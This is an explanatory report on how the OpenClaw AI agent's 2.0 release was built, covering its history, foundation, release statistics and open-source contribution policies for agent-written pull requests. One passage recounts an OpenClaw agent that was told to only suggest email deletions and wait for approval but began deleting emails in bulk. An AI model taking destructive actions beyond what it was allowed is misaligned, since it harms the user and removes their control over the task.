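# How 933 contributors and their AI agents built OpenClaw 2.0

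## OpenClaw and how open-source contributions work

OpenClaw is a free AI agent that runs on its user's own computer, takes requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and carries them out using the user's files, programs and online accounts. It is open source, which means anyone may read, copy and change the code, and propose changes to the original. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025, and a nonprofit, the OpenClaw Foundation, now looks after it.

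On 30 August 2026, the project released version 2026.8.1 under the name OpenClaw 2.0. According to the release announcement, 933 contributors took part, 569 of them for the first time, and the release combined more than 16,000 proposed changes. Contributors often had AI agents write the code, and the core team used OpenClaw itself to work on the release.

### What OpenClaw does

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs software called a harness, which gives it the user's request and a set of tools, such as a file editor or a web browser. The harness runs whichever tool the model picks and returns the result, repeating this until the task is done. Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, describes OpenClaw as a harness. Users connect it to a model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or to one running on their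 own machine. A coding agent is a model in a harness that lets it read files, edit code and run commands to finish a programming task.

OpenClaw's central program is the Gateway. The README, the introductory page to OpenClaw's code, describes it as the local control point for conversations, tools and connections to messaging services. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the user starts one Gateway on a laptop or a server and can then write to the agent from any connected app. The agent keeps its memory between conversations in plain text files, which both it and the user can edit. *Agents Unleashed* lists several of these files: one contains information about the user, another contains rules for the agent's behaviour, and a third contains instructions for when and how to connect to different applications.

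The release announcement gives two examples of everyday use. In one, the agent watches an inbox for emails from a school and sends a Telegram message when homework is due. In the other, the user's brother texts to ask which iPad the user bought for their father, and the agent finds the receipt in the user's email and sends him the answer.

Even these small errands need access to private accounts, and OpenClaw's tools run directly on the user's machine unless the user sets up a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what a program can reach. In February 2026, Summer Yue asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete from an inbox, but to do nothing without approval. The agent began deleting emails in bulk. Yue could not stop it by phone and had to run to the computer. According to Yue, whose explanation Willison (2026) reproduces, the inbox was so large that the agent had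 to condense its record of the conversation, and the instruction to wait was lost. A bad change to a program with this much access can do far more damage than a crash, so it matters how changes get into the code.

### From bug report to release

OpenClaw's code is in a repository, a collection of files and a record of every change to them. Each saved set of changes is called a commit. The repository is on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together.

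*The Clawtributor* (Kip, 2026) recounts a small repair from September 2026 that followed the usual path into an open-source repository. Kip is an OpenClaw agent that runs on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, for its owner, Ben Welsh. In OpenClaw's browser app, the long names of some stored secrets ran into the next column. The repair began with a screenshot of the fault, which became a bug report. On GitHub, a report like this is called an issue, a public entry that describes a fault or requests a feature and that other people can comment on.

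Outsiders cannot edit the repository directly, so a contributor who wants to write the repair normally starts by making a fork. GitHub's *Pull requests documentation* describes a fork as one's own copy of a project, used to make changes and propose them back to the original. The contributor works on a branch of the fork, a separate line of edits that leaves the main line of code unchanged. Kip's repair was a few lines of CSS, the language that controls how a web page looks. The app now shortens a long name on desktop screens and shows the full name in a pop-up label, while on phones the name still wraps onto a new line.

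Next, the contributor opens a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch into another. Merging a change means accepting it into the project's main line. Each pull request has its own page, where reviewers can find the discussion, the commits and the results of automatic checks, according to GitHub's *Pull requests*.

Continuous integration, or CI, runs the checks. Whenever someone proposes a change, CI builds the program with that change and runs the project's tests, which are short programs that each try one piece of the software and compare the result with the correct one. Kip's pull request included browser tests that should fail if a later edit breaks the column again. A fault like that, where something that worked before an update fails after it, is called a regression. CI finds only the faults that somebody thought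 to test for, and it cannot determine whether the change belongs in the project.

That decision belongs to a maintainer, who has the right and duty to review contributions. The maintainer reads the code, considers whether it solves the problem and what else it might affect, and then merges it, asks for changes or closes the pull request. This work takes time. In the spring 2026 version of its contribution guide, OpenClaw told people applying to be maintainers that it expected "active, consistent involvement" and added maintainers "slowly and deliberately".

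Kip's fix was merged, but four more pull requests from the same account were still open on the day of the post, including one for a new tool that lists unresolved questions in an agent's notes. A new feature is harder to judge than a fix because a maintainer has to decide whether the project should have it and, if so, maintain it. So under the early 2026 version of OpenClaw's contributor guide, people could submit small fixes directly as pull requests but were asked to discuss new features with the project first.

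Most users get merged code only when they install the next release, a numbered version of the software. A fix may therefore reach them days or weeks after a maintainer accepts it, and a bug that reviewers missed can go unnoticed for just as long. For a large release, a team may copy the code to a separate release branch and fix bugs there while the main branch keeps changing.

### From weekend project to foundation

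Steinberger had already built one successful software company. Roytburg (2026), in *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?*, writes that he spent 13 years on PSPDFKit, whose code displays PDF documents in other companies' apps, and left in 2023 after a reported €100 million sale. He returned to programming in 2025, when he found that AI could do much of the routine work.

The first commit to what became OpenClaw dates from 24 November 2025, when the project was called Warelay and was a tool for relaying WhatsApp messages. Willison traced its later names through the repository's record: CLAWDIS in December, Clawdbot in January, Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw on 30 January. Clawdbot was a pun on Claude, the name of Anthropic's models, and Steinberger changed it after Anthropic's lawyers asked him to reconsider, as he wrote in OpenClaw's renaming announcement.

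By then, Steinberger reported, the project had more than 100,000 stars (one-click bookmarks from GitHub users) and had drawn two million website visitors in a single week. Some of the attention came from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened around the same time. Steinberger also wrote that he could no longer maintain the project alone, and that he was adding maintainers and looking for a way to pay them.

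In mid-February he announced that he was joining OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On 15 February, Willison counted 196,000 stars on the repository and 10,000 commits from 600 contributors. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* reports about 388,000 stars, 81,000 forks and more than 80,000 commits by 26 August, four days before the release of 2.0.

Between those two dates, the stars doubled and the commits grew eightfold. Work on the code sped up even though public curiosity had been falling for months. Franzen puts the peak of that curiosity in March 2026, based on Google searches, and TechSpot attributes the decline to rival companies that built the same idea into their own products. Commits at least track activity inside the project, which was very high in the period that led to 2.0, but neither number measures quality, since a star takes one click and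 a commit can be a single corrected letter.

### The Foundation, its sponsors and its people

Accounts of the OpenClaw Foundation date it anywhere from February to July 2026 because they refer to different steps. Steinberger announced the plan along with his move to OpenAI, on 15 February according to Roytburg. On his blog, steipete, he wrote that OpenClaw "will move to a foundation" and that he was still working on it. On 3 March, the investor Dave Morin, who was helping to set up the foundation, explained how it had come into existence in This Week in Startups' *How the OpenClaw foundation bullet-proofed its future* (2026). But in a talk on 17 April, Steinberger described it as almost operational and delayed by the American banking system, according to cussid-huaz's notes in *OpenClaw Foundation*. The notes are one listener's summary, though they fit the rest of the record.

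The Foundation was announced in February and formally launched in the summer. July is the best estimate for when it began full operation. TechSpot dates the move to a nonprofit to that month, and OpenClaw's undated statement introducing the Foundation presents the first full-time staff and mentions a gathering in Seattle on 11 August as the next event. The Foundation had been working in public for at most two months when 2.0 came out.

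The OpenClaw Foundation began with ten employees, six of them engineers. Volunteers and people paid by other companies do much of the remaining work. The Chinese technology company Tencent supplies full-time maintainers, and a team at the software company Red Hat includes a core maintainer. Red Hat also became a sponsor of the Foundation, which Watt (2026) announced in *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future* on 9 September, after the release. The largest donor is the University of Michigan. OpenAI, another major donor, also supports the project's inference, meaning the running of AI models, and Blacksmith provides machines for automatic tests. A project that copied OpenClaw's way of working without such sponsors would have to pay for the models and machines itself.

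The sponsorship is also relevant to who controls the project. The home page of OpenClaw's documentation promises that "no lab owns it", and the legal arrangements support that. The Foundation is a nonprofit, and the code's MIT licence lets anyone copy it and develop it separately. OpenAI's influence is harder to determine. It pays some of OpenClaw's bills and employs Steinberger, who leads a team there on shared product improvements. The Foundation's launch statement leaves decisions about OpenClaw with him, "especially the technical ones".

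Vincent Koc is the Foundation's chief architect and a core maintainer, and previously worked on AI research and evaluation at the software company Comet, according to AI Engineer's *Vincent Koc*. Koc told GitHub that he turned to security work to get noticed because Steinberger had ignored him at first. Hannes Rudolph, the community manager, wrote the 2.0 announcement. Josh Lehman, a developer at the company Martian Engineering, is also a maintainer.

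Contributors once had to learn a good deal about a project's code before changing it, which limited the number of pull requests. A coding agent can now do much of that learning and write all the code. Koc told GitHub that a good proportion of the first-time pull requests the project merged came from people who are not developers and simply had a problem to solve. Steinberger calls them "prompt requests" because the contributor may have done little more than instruct an AI. Maintainers are still responsible for the code they merge, and OpenClaw can read email and delete files on the machines where it runs. Projects therefore need a way to decide what to accept when almost anyone can produce working code in an afternoon.

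## What the release figures count

According to OpenClaw's announcement, version 2.0 included more than 16,000 pull requests, about half of all those ever merged into the project's code. Of the 933 contributors, 569, or 61%, were new. The pull requests average about 17 per contributor. Over the seven weeks since the previous release, they average about 327 a day, or one every 4.4 minutes.

A few maintainers made a large share of the changes, most newcomers probably made one or two, and some of the work predated the seven weeks, so neither average describes how the work went. Anyone comparing these numbers with another project's also needs to know what OpenClaw counted as a change and as a contributor.

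### Kinds of change

OpenClaw's release notes, *v2026.8.1*, give a larger total of 17,675 pull requests and commits that the project analysed for the release. The extra entries are probably direct commits, which people with write access add to the main branch without opening a pull request. If "over 16,000" pull requests means fewer than 17,000, there were between about 700 and 1,700 extra entries, and pull requests made up at least 90% of the total.

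OpenClaw classifies 6,364 of the 17,675 changes as mainly relevant to the people who build and maintain the software. Of these, 6,016 are routine maintenance, about a third of the whole release. For example, one reformats a test file, another updates checksums (short codes that reveal whether a file has changed), and another adds a missing credit to the change log. The other 348 are 251 fixes, 70 documentation changes and 27 improvements, most of them to tests, translations and release tools.

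That leaves 11,311 changes, or 64%, that affect the product itself:

- **Installation:** OpenClaw reworked the installers and the guided setup, which can now reuse AI subscriptions and local models the user already has.
- **Messaging:** OpenClaw changed how the agent sends and receives messages on Telegram, Slack, Discord and other services, and how it recovers them after a restart.
- **Models:** OpenClaw sped up the choice of a model and improved its reports of usage and estimated cost.
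- **Apps:** OpenClaw extended its phone and Mac apps and added one for Wear OS watches.
- **Plugins:** OpenClaw let administrators install and remove add-ons from the browser app.
- **Everyday use:** OpenClaw grouped many other changes under "quality of life", including conversation history, backups, voice calls and work on remote machines.

The announcement also mentions memory, automations, the browser app and security.

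The balance between improvements and bug fixes varies widely by area. The release notes list 23 improvements and nearly 300 fixes for delivering and recovering messages, and 25 improvements and about 110 fixes for installing and managing plugins. For past conversations and long-running work, they list nearly 120 improvements and about 30 fixes. Much of 2.0 was therefore repair work, even in areas that the announcement presents as new.

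The split between maintenance and product changes is rough. The maintainers' list includes a fix for duplicate replies after a restart and a new sidebar group for pinned conversations, which users would both notice. Software probably did at least some of the sorting, since one pull request on the same list corrects how the change log classifies entries by their labels and titles.

Pull requests also differ greatly in size, but the headline figure counts each one once. If a program doesn't close the connection after a request to another service fails, the connection may keep using memory. OpenClaw fixed this fault and close variants of it in at least 11 separate pull requests, for services including Google Chat, GitHub Copilot, Ollama and Microsoft Teams. But a single pull request moved all conversations and their transcripts into a new kind of database. According to TechSpot, the move makes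 it hard to go back to an older version, and the project recommends a backup before upgrading.

Some entries also correct others. The record includes the repair of a sidebar file accidentally cut short and the reversal of accidental edits to the Gateway's message format. Four pull requests in quick succession adjust the same check that runs before a merge. A team that makes and fixes mistakes quickly will have a higher count than one that gets the change right the first time.

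### How unevenly people shared the work

OpenClaw has not published the number of pull requests per author for 2.0, and its change lists give titles and numbers without names. Daily reports on the maintainers' activity show that individual contributors' output can differ widely. On 23 May, according to OpenClaw (2026), Steinberger had 162 commits and 64 pull requests, the most of the 16 maintainers active that day. Two days later, OpenClaw recorded 240 commits and 148 pull requests for one maintainer, and one commit and two pull requests for another, Omar Shahine of Microsoft.

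These reports cover several of the project's repositories, and both days fall well before the release. They still show that the average of 17 pull requests per contributor is a poor guide to how many any one person contributed. Someone who kept up 64 a day for seven weeks would reach about 3,100, almost a fifth of the pull requests in the release.

The 569 newcomers are a clear majority of the contributors but may have written only a small part of the code. If they made two pull requests each, which is a guess, they account for about 1,100, or 7% of the total. The other 364 contributors would then have made about 41 each on average, and the maintainers among them far more.

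The notes for a later release, *v2026.9.1*, allow a rough estimate of the core team's share. They include thanks to people by account name after most kinds of change. Of the first 119 entries, which cover installation and the browser app, 57 include no thanks, and the same account appears in 29 others. A second copy of the notes credits Steinberger with at least seven of the 57. The entries without thanks are therefore probably often the work of core maintainers, which would put the team's share in these areas at around half or more. The share in 2.0 may have been different, and these entries are mostly about the interface, so someone who specialises in it will appear unusually often.

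"Contributor" is also a loose term. In the notes for OpenClaw's *v2026.8.2*, the entry for one pull request, which prevents a chat service from hanging at shutdown, includes thanks to five accounts. Some of the people thanked in these notes probably reported a fault or worked on an earlier attempt to fix it. One list of thanks includes @cursoragent, apparently the account of the coding agent Cursor. The July release notes also include thanks to @steipete-oai, which looks like a second account of Steinberger's.

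If OpenClaw used the same credits to count contributors to 2.0, the 933 are accounts that helped in some way, including some that wrote no code. The number is still large compared with the 600 that Willison counted in February for the project's entire history.

### When the work happened

OpenClaw's *v2026.7.1* (2026) dates the previous release to 13 July, 48 days before 2.0. The rate of 327 pull requests a day is based on the assumption that the maintainers merged them all in those 48 days, and the item numbers show that some of the work began earlier.

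GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in a single sequence, so an item's number shows roughly when someone opened it. On the maintainers' list for 2.0, the numbers run from 101,748 to 133,308. The list includes number 107,040, which published the documentation for the July release. About a sixth of the range lies below that number, so contributors had opened those items before the July documentation was ready. The team had probably already split off a release branch for July, so later additions to the main line had to wait for 2.0. A few pull requests are much older, such as number 45,315, which corrects the text placed before certain replies.

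Commit counts give a second estimate. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), a study of OpenClaw's history and the public registry of add-on instructions for it, counted 68,858 commits in the main repository up to 15 July. GitHub listed more than 80,000 on 26 August. That is an increase of about 11,000 in six weeks, or 265 a day. At that pace, about 12,000 commits would have been added between 15 July and the release. Since a merged pull request normally adds at least one commit, the maintainers could not have merged 16,000 in that time. Around 4,000, a quarter of the total, would have to date from before mid-July. GitHub's number is rounded, so the true share may be smaller.

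The same figures show that development was steady over the summer after a very busy spring, although OpenClaw's announcement describes it as speeding up while releases paused. The rate of 265 commits a day is only slightly above the June average of 237, calculated from Xiong and Zhang's monthly count, and about half the average for May, when monthly commits peaked at 16,832.

Half of all the pull requests OpenClaw has ever merged came in the seven weeks covered by 2.0, although the number of commits in that period was ordinary. The 17,675 changes in 2.0 correspond to only about a fifth of the project's commits. The best explanation is that the maintainers changed how they submit their own work. On 11 May, OpenClaw recorded 737 commits across its repositories but only 146 merged pull requests. Some of those pull requests may have contained several commits, but many of the 737 were probably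 direct commits. Version 2026.8.2 had only ten direct commits alongside 784 pull requests.

A maintainer who starts opening a pull request for each change adds to the count without doing any more work. The half reported in the announcement therefore partly reflects better record-keeping. Opening pull requests can still be an improvement, because others get a chance to object before the merge. But the reported half overstates growth, and the commit figures are a safer guide.

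### How much of the submitted work was merged

Xiong and Zhang also retrieved 94,248 of the first 96,000 items in OpenClaw's numbering and found that 54,118 were pull requests. In March, people opened 16,859 pull requests, about as many as the maintainers merged for all of 2.0. The study's records end just before the range of item numbers that contains most of the work for 2.0, so they can be compared with the release figures as a before and after.

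If 16,000 pull requests were half of all those ever merged, the maintainers had merged about 16,000 before 2.0, or roughly 30% of the 54,118 that people had opened. The estimate is crude because some of the 54,118 were still waiting for a decision, but it agrees with the low merge rate that Greptile, which makes an AI code reviewer, measured in the spring.

The maintainers merged a much higher share of pull requests for 2.0. The range from 101,748 to 133,308 contains about 31,600 issues and pull requests. Even if all of them had been pull requests, 16,000 merges would be about half. The true share must have been higher, since many were issues. If 57% of new items were pull requests, as in the study's records, people opened about 18,000 in this range, and the maintainers merged nearly nine out of ten. That estimate is probably too high, because the proportion of pull requests may have grown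 and some of the merged ones came from before the range. These figures can only narrow the share to somewhere between half and nine-tenths.

The maintainers' own pull requests can explain much of the rise. Maintainers know what the project wants and can merge their own work, so nearly all of it gets in. When they stopped committing directly and began opening pull requests, the overall merge rate went up, even if an outsider's chances stayed the same. This is an inference from the commit figures, and testing it would require separate merge rates for maintainers and for everyone else.

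The spring figures also come from a different group of contributors. Greptile's *A statistical study of PRs opened on openclaw/openclaw* found four contributors whose pull requests to add the search engine SearXNG had exactly the same title. More than ten people had independently tried to add it. The project needed SearXNG support only once, so most of these attempts would have failed however good the code was. Public interest in OpenClaw fell after March, so there may have been fewer duplicates by the summer.

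A merge rate measures the share of pull requests opened in a given period that were merged, while a release record includes only the merged ones. The 16,000 figure therefore leaves out every proposal that a maintainer or bot rejected, and the time spent reading it. Someone planning to run a project like this should budget for all submissions, including those that won't be merged.

### Later releases

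Before 2.0, OpenClaw had published 106 releases in 230 days. If those releases contained the other half of all merged pull requests, they averaged about 150 each. Some were larger. The notes for a June beta, *2026.6.9 beta.1*, record 375 pull requests merged since the previous version.

The two releases after 2.0 were larger than that average but far smaller than 2.0 itself:

| Release | Pull requests | Direct commits | Contributors | Pull requests per contributor |
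|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026.8.1 (2.0) | over 16,000 | about 700 to 1,700 (estimate) | 933 | 17 |
| 2026.8.2 | 784 | 10 | 134 | 6 |
| 2026.9.1, longer copy of the notes | 1,186 | 28 | 281 | 4 |
| 2026.9.1, shorter copy of the notes | 922 | 6 | 241 | 4 |

The figures for 2026.8.2 come from OpenClaw's *v2026.8.2*. For 2026.9.1, two copies of the notes give different totals. The shorter copy, on a second documentation site that OpenClaw runs, lacks many of the highest-numbered entries in the longer one. It is probably an earlier draft, written before the last few hundred pull requests were added. The totals differ by 264 pull requests and 40 contributors, so OpenClaw's figures depend on when someone generates them.

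OpenClaw 2.0 had more than 13 times as many pull requests as 2026.9.1, but only about three times as many contributors. The long gap before the release probably explains part of this. A maintainer who works every day adds more pull requests the longer a release stays open, but counts as one contributor whether it takes one week or seven. A long gap therefore raises the average number of pull requests per contributor, even if nobody works any faster.

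## Deciding who may contribute and what they must show

A coding agent can produce a pull request in minutes, but a maintainer needs about as long as before to review it. According to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, developers merged about 25 million pull requests on the site in January 2023 and now merge more than 90 million a month. A project that takes work from anyone can receive more pull requests than its maintainers have time to review. They have to decide whose pull requests they will read and how much checking contributors must do first.

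### The surge of early 2026

OpenClaw met this problem within weeks of becoming popular. Rahul Bathija of Greptile reported on 8 May 2026 that the project received two pull requests a week in December and 3,400 a week by February. Maintainers merged about 48% of pull requests before the surge and less than 9.3% after it. One contributor submitted 106 in one day, a median of three seconds apart. Nobody can check a change that quickly, so software must have sent them.

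Greptile sells AI agents that review pull requests, and OpenClaw uses them. The company sees the submissions directly, but it also gains if people believe that human reviewers can't keep up. Bathija doesn't give the dates of his sample, the number of pull requests behind each percentage, or whether he counted those still waiting for a decision as unmerged. The last omission could matter a lot, since the estimate above is that roughly 30% of all pull requests before 2.0 were merged. Maintainers may have merged part of the backlog after Greptile counted, or their own pull requests may have raised the later figure.

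The starting figure of 48% is also weak. If it describes December alone, it comes from about ten pull requests. Merged pull requests rose from about one a week (48% of two) to about 316 (9.3% of 3,400), but the merge rate fell because submissions grew faster.

Greptile also found that contributors with a longer history at OpenClaw had more of their pull requests merged. The merge rate was 8.2% for first-time contributors, 10.3% for people with two to five pull requests, and 18.6% for people with more than five. Bathija treats this as filtering by reputation. But experienced contributors also know the code better, and people whose first attempts fail may give up, so the gap could exist even if maintainers ignored reputation.

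Bathija's figures for different kinds of change have a similar problem. Maintainers merged 9% of new features but 35% of refactors, which reorganise code without changing what it does. He concludes that work requiring a deep understanding of the code succeeds more often. But in the spring OpenClaw told outsiders not to submit refactors unless a maintainer had asked for them. If most people followed that rule, many of the remaining refactors were ones the maintainers had requested or written.

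The examples of duplicated work are more convincing because they don't depend on how Greptile calculated a percentage. Six people independently fixed the same language-setting bug in OpenClaw's connection to Brave Search, and two of them submitted fixes with identical titles 94 minutes apart. Five people found the same fault in the part of the program that runs the agent. Bathija attributes the overlap to contributors using the same few coding agents with similar instructions.

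### How other projects limit contributions

Some projects have stopped taking outside code. In *Stay away from my trash!*, Ruiz (2026) explained why his drawing tool, tldraw, would automatically close pull requests from outsiders. He had no objection to AI-written code, which his own team produces, but outsiders were sending careless AI-generated pull requests. One of his scripts made the problem worse by turning his hurried notes into neat, detailed issues, some of which described bugs that didn't exist. Outsiders gave these issues to their coding agents, which wrote fixes for the nonexistent bugs.

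Ruiz would have read each issue first and decided whether it made sense. Outsiders lacked the knowledge to do that, and once Ruiz had done it, his own agent could write the code. He concluded that outside code was probably worth less than the time needed to review it, so he asked outsiders for bug reports and discussion instead. According to GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, the widely used database SQLite also accepts bug reports but no outside code.

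Ruiz had complained that GitHub gave maintainers too little control over who could contribute. A month later, on 13 February, GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) announced two options. A project can turn off pull requests, or let only people with write access open them while everyone else can still read and comment.

A project that doesn't accept outside pull requests loses a way to find and train its next maintainers. Fred Schott acknowledged this risk in Latent Space's *PR not welcome*. His agent framework, Flue, turns every outside pull request into an issue or a discussion, and he had no full answer to what would happen if the few remaining developers went on vacation. The loss would have affected OpenClaw quickly, since it told would-be maintainers to start by contributing pull requests.

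A milder measure is to limit how many pull requests one person can have open at once. GitHub added this option in June (*Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). Someone who reaches the limit must close a pull request, or have one merged, before opening another. Maintainers can exempt people they trust, and pull requests opened by an AI agent count towards its user's limit. In August, GitHub extended the option to all of an organisation's repositories together (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

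WooCommerce, which makes software for online shops, set its limit at three. GitHub doesn't count draft pull requests, which their authors have marked as unfinished, so some people opened many of them. WooCommerce then included drafts in its limit.

The main argument for a cap is that it makes contributors choose their best work before a maintainer sees any of it. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, another AI agent project, told GitHub that the limit had made his team want to review pull requests again. GitHub offers testimonials like this but no figures on the effect, and it has a product to promote. A cap in one project also doesn't stop people from sending pull requests to hundreds of others, a problem GitHub says it is trying to solve.

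Flooding can also move from pull requests to issues. By the end of June, maintainers could also let only people with write access open issues, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub extends contribution controls from PRs to issues* (2026). This setting has a bigger drawback than a cap on pull requests, because ordinary users can no longer report bugs there.

Other projects want contributors to discuss their changes before submitting code. Godot's *Contribution policy 2026* (2026) announced that anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests to the game engine would need permission to submit a new feature or a major refactor. Godot also bars substantial AI-written code and requires contributors to disclose smaller uses of AI. Its volunteer reviewers put up with tedious work partly because they are teaching a possible future maintainer, and they see no point in teaching a model that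 won't retain their feedback.

The terminal project Ghostty lets contributors use AI to write code if they understand the result, but it also screens newcomers. Before opening a first pull request, they must describe the proposed change in their own words and wait for a maintainer to vouch for them. Ghostty's creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, released the software for this system as Vouch. Each project that adopts it decides whom to vouch for and can block people it has "denounced" (Willison, 2026).

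Requiring permission first saves contributors from building something the project doesn't want. But maintainers must spend time on the discussions, and someone with a one-line fix may not bother to ask. Godot avoids the second problem by letting newcomers submit bug fixes and documentation without permission.

AutoGPT stayed open to agent-written work and made contributors do more of the checking. Tindle told GitHub that an outside contribution is "basically somebody else paying for your compute". His team first tried better written guidelines, which had no effect because coding agents didn't look for them. It then put instructions in files that agents load automatically, and set these conditions:

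- **Description:** Contributors must follow a template. Its section on testing is worded so that an agent starts the program and tries the change.
- **Tests:** The backend, the part of the program that runs on the server, requires tests that exercise at least 80% of the code.
- **Signature:** Contributors must sign a legal agreement in a web browser, which agents currently do badly. AutoGPT closes the pull request if nobody has signed after a week.

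Tindle says the team now gets almost no broken pull requests. Many that work still don't fit the team's plans, and tests can't detect that.

### What OpenClaw asks contributors to do

OpenClaw combined several of these approaches. It welcomed AI-assisted work from anyone, asked for discussion before new features, and required evidence. It also set a limit of 20 open pull requests per author, nearly seven times WooCommerce's, which a bot enforces.

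In the spring version of its contribution guide, OpenClaw told people to keep each pull request to one topic and explain what it changed and why. They first had to build the program and run its tests on their own computers. Anyone with access to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was supposed to run a Codex review locally and deal with the findings. OpenClaw called this "the current highest standard of AI review". If a review bot commented later, the contributor had to answer it and mark the comment as resolved so that maintainers wouldn't have to.

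These rules move work and cost from the maintainers to contributors, who may pass the work on to an agent. They also favour people who can pay for good AI tools, although only contributors with access to Codex had to run its review.

OpenClaw refused unrequested refactors. It also refused pull requests that only tried to fix tests already failing on the main branch, because the maintainers were tracking those failures. Another copy of the guide from the same spring, in a separate OpenClaw fork, contains neither ban, so the project probably added them during those months. Both bans make sense, because a coding agent can easily find a failing test or an untidy file without knowing what users need.

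The project also tightened its rules where a mistake would be hard to undo. Contributors could not edit certain security files unless the person responsible asked for the change or was already reviewing it. In August, OpenClaw began requiring discussion of significant changes to its SQLite database, which now holds users' conversations.

OpenClaw's *Pull request review flow* suggests test output, screenshots, recordings or logs as evidence, depending on the change. For a visual change, contributors should show the screen before and after. They must also remove passwords and private information themselves. Logs from a personal agent, for example, can contain its owner's messages.

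Steinberger especially values transcripts of the contributor's conversation with the coding agent. He told GitHub that transcripts let maintainers see how the person arrived at the change, and that screenshots can prove someone tested it. A transcript can show, for example, whether the contributor described a real problem or just told an agent to find something to fix. But people can edit transcripts, and a screenshot shows only one case that worked. Maintainers can use this evidence to decide what to check, but they still have to check the change themselves.

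OpenClaw also tried a simpler test of effort. Its February guide, *Submitting a PR* (2026), asked people to put the code word "lobster-biscuit" in the description if they had read the instructions. A missing code word could identify submissions made without reading the guide. But an agent that loads the guide can add the word as easily as a person can, and including it didn't show whether the contributor understood the change.

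OpenClaw had stricter rules for two kinds of submission. It wanted maintainer applications to be written entirely by people. It also asked anyone reporting a security hole to show how to reproduce it, what harm it could do and how to fix it, and gave low priority to reports without these details. The project explained that it was receiving many findings from AI scanners.

### The rule on declaring AI help

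From its first contribution guide until shortly before 2.0, OpenClaw asked contributors to declare AI help. The rule was introduced on 2 January 2026, according to a dated copy of the guide from OpenClaw. The original text is in Clawdis' *docs*; Clawdis was one of the project's earlier names. In it, the project welcomed work built with Codex, Claude or other tools and asked contributors to mark the pull request as AI-assisted, state how thoroughly they had tested it, include prompts or session logs if possible, and confirm that they understood the code.

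The label's stated purpose was transparency, "so reviewers know what to look for", and it was never meant to keep out AI-written code. In February, OpenClaw added fields for the models used and the contributor's estimate of the effort involved. In the spring, the guide still included the original four requests, along with a newer one for a local Codex review.

The rule ended with pull request 132,968, listed among the changes in OpenClaw 2.0 as "docs: remove AI-assistance disclosure requirement for PRs". The list gives no date or reason. Judging from the pull request's number, someone opened it around 23 August, assuming new items arrived steadily between the July release and Kip's pull request in September. Maintainers must have merged it by 30 August, when 2.0 came out. The old rule was therefore in force for almost all the work on the release.

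The introductory page that OpenClaw published around the time of the release still welcomed AI-assisted pull requests, so removing the label did not mean the project had turned against AI. OpenClaw most likely removed the label because it was no longer useful. When most contributors use coding agents, reviewers learn little from seeing a pull request marked as AI-assisted, and maintainers can't reliably check whether an unmarked one is human work. Steinberger had also told GitHub that nobody cared who wrote the code as long as the contributor had thought about the feature.

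Another objection to such rules is that they discourage honesty. In *AI-assisted drafts and disclosure*, a post to a mailing list for Bitcoin developers, Usiwoma (2025) argued that the label would carry a stigma even if nobody intended it to. Contributors who expect the label to count against them have a reason to leave it out, and then the rule mostly burdens those who follow it. This is less of a worry in a project that calls AI-assisted work "first-class", as OpenClaw did.

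Disclosure makes more sense at Godot, where reviewers need to know about AI use to enforce a ban. At OpenClaw, information about testing was always more useful than the label, and the project still requests it in its current review instructions. However, researchers can't count labels to get a minimum figure for AI-assisted work in later releases, as they could have for 2.0.

### Who the newcomers were

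In what Steinberger calls a "prompt request", the contributor's description of the problem can be more useful than the agent's code, which the maintainers may keep, rewrite or throw away. Someone who can't read the code can still describe exactly when their messages arrive twice and confirm that a fix works.

Koc's statement that a good proportion of merged first-time pull requests came from non-developers is the best available evidence about these people, but it is weak. He gave no number, and GitHub filmed the interview about six months into the project, in roughly May 2026, so he was not describing the 569 newcomers to 2.0. The newcomers may have had similar backgrounds to the earlier contributors, but interest in OpenClaw had fallen by the summer, and those who still contributed may have been more committed or skilled.

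His account is also hard to reconcile with the rule that contributors confirm they understand what their code does. A person who has never programmed can do little more than repeat the agent's explanation. The maintainers seem to have cared more about whether the person understood the problem. They looked for good ideas in imperfect submissions and often finished the code themselves. A newcomer's merged pull request is therefore a poor measure of their programming ability, and welcoming non-developers takes up maintainers' time.

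Some newcomers were very experienced. Brad Groux, who runs the company Digital Meld, came looking for a way to connect OpenClaw to Microsoft Teams and became a maintainer. Val Alexander started by answering questions in the community's voice chat. Both found a need before they offered code, much as Koc did when he turned to security.

A newcomer can also be an AI agent with its own GitHub account. One such agent, Kip, received the role of "Clawtributor" in OpenClaw's online chat community after its first merge in September. A count of first-time contributors may therefore include accounts whose owners did little beyond setting up an agent. Kip's proposal for a tool that lists unresolved questions had been open for more than two months, since its number, 105,550, dates it to before the July release.

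### Copied pull requests and automated factories

OpenClaw's openness also attracted people who wanted credit or publicity. The project displayed badges showing each contributor's number of merged pull requests, and maintainers treated a high number as a sign of trust. Koc told GitHub that people responded by copying other contributors' pull requests to build up credibility. If a maintainer merged the copy, the copier got the credit, so before merging anything, the team had to work out which of several similar submissions was the original. Steinberger also described a company that used an automated pull request to promote its product.

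Josh Lehman said that some other contributors had several hundred pull requests each, produced by "automated software factories" that searched the project for issues to fix. Such a factory can repair real bugs, but it can also turn one person's carelessly written issue into a polished change that nobody needs, as happened to Ruiz. Most of the burden falls on the maintainers, while the factory's owner may gain a merge record even if only a few attempts succeed.

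A cap of 20 limits how much one account can do at a time, but a copier can easily stay under it. Requiring evidence doesn't stop copying either, since a copier can take the screenshots and test results along with the code. To catch copies, maintainers need to compare submissions and check which came first.

These cases show a risk in relying on sender reputation, as Greptile recommends. GitHub plans to let contributors bypass its limits automatically based on signals such as account age or an earlier merge in the same project, but OpenClaw's copiers were trying to get just such a merge. OpenClaw still gives reputation some weight, and for 2.0 it began sending trusted contributors' pull requests to faster test machines. This reward is fairly safe because the code still has to pass the tests.

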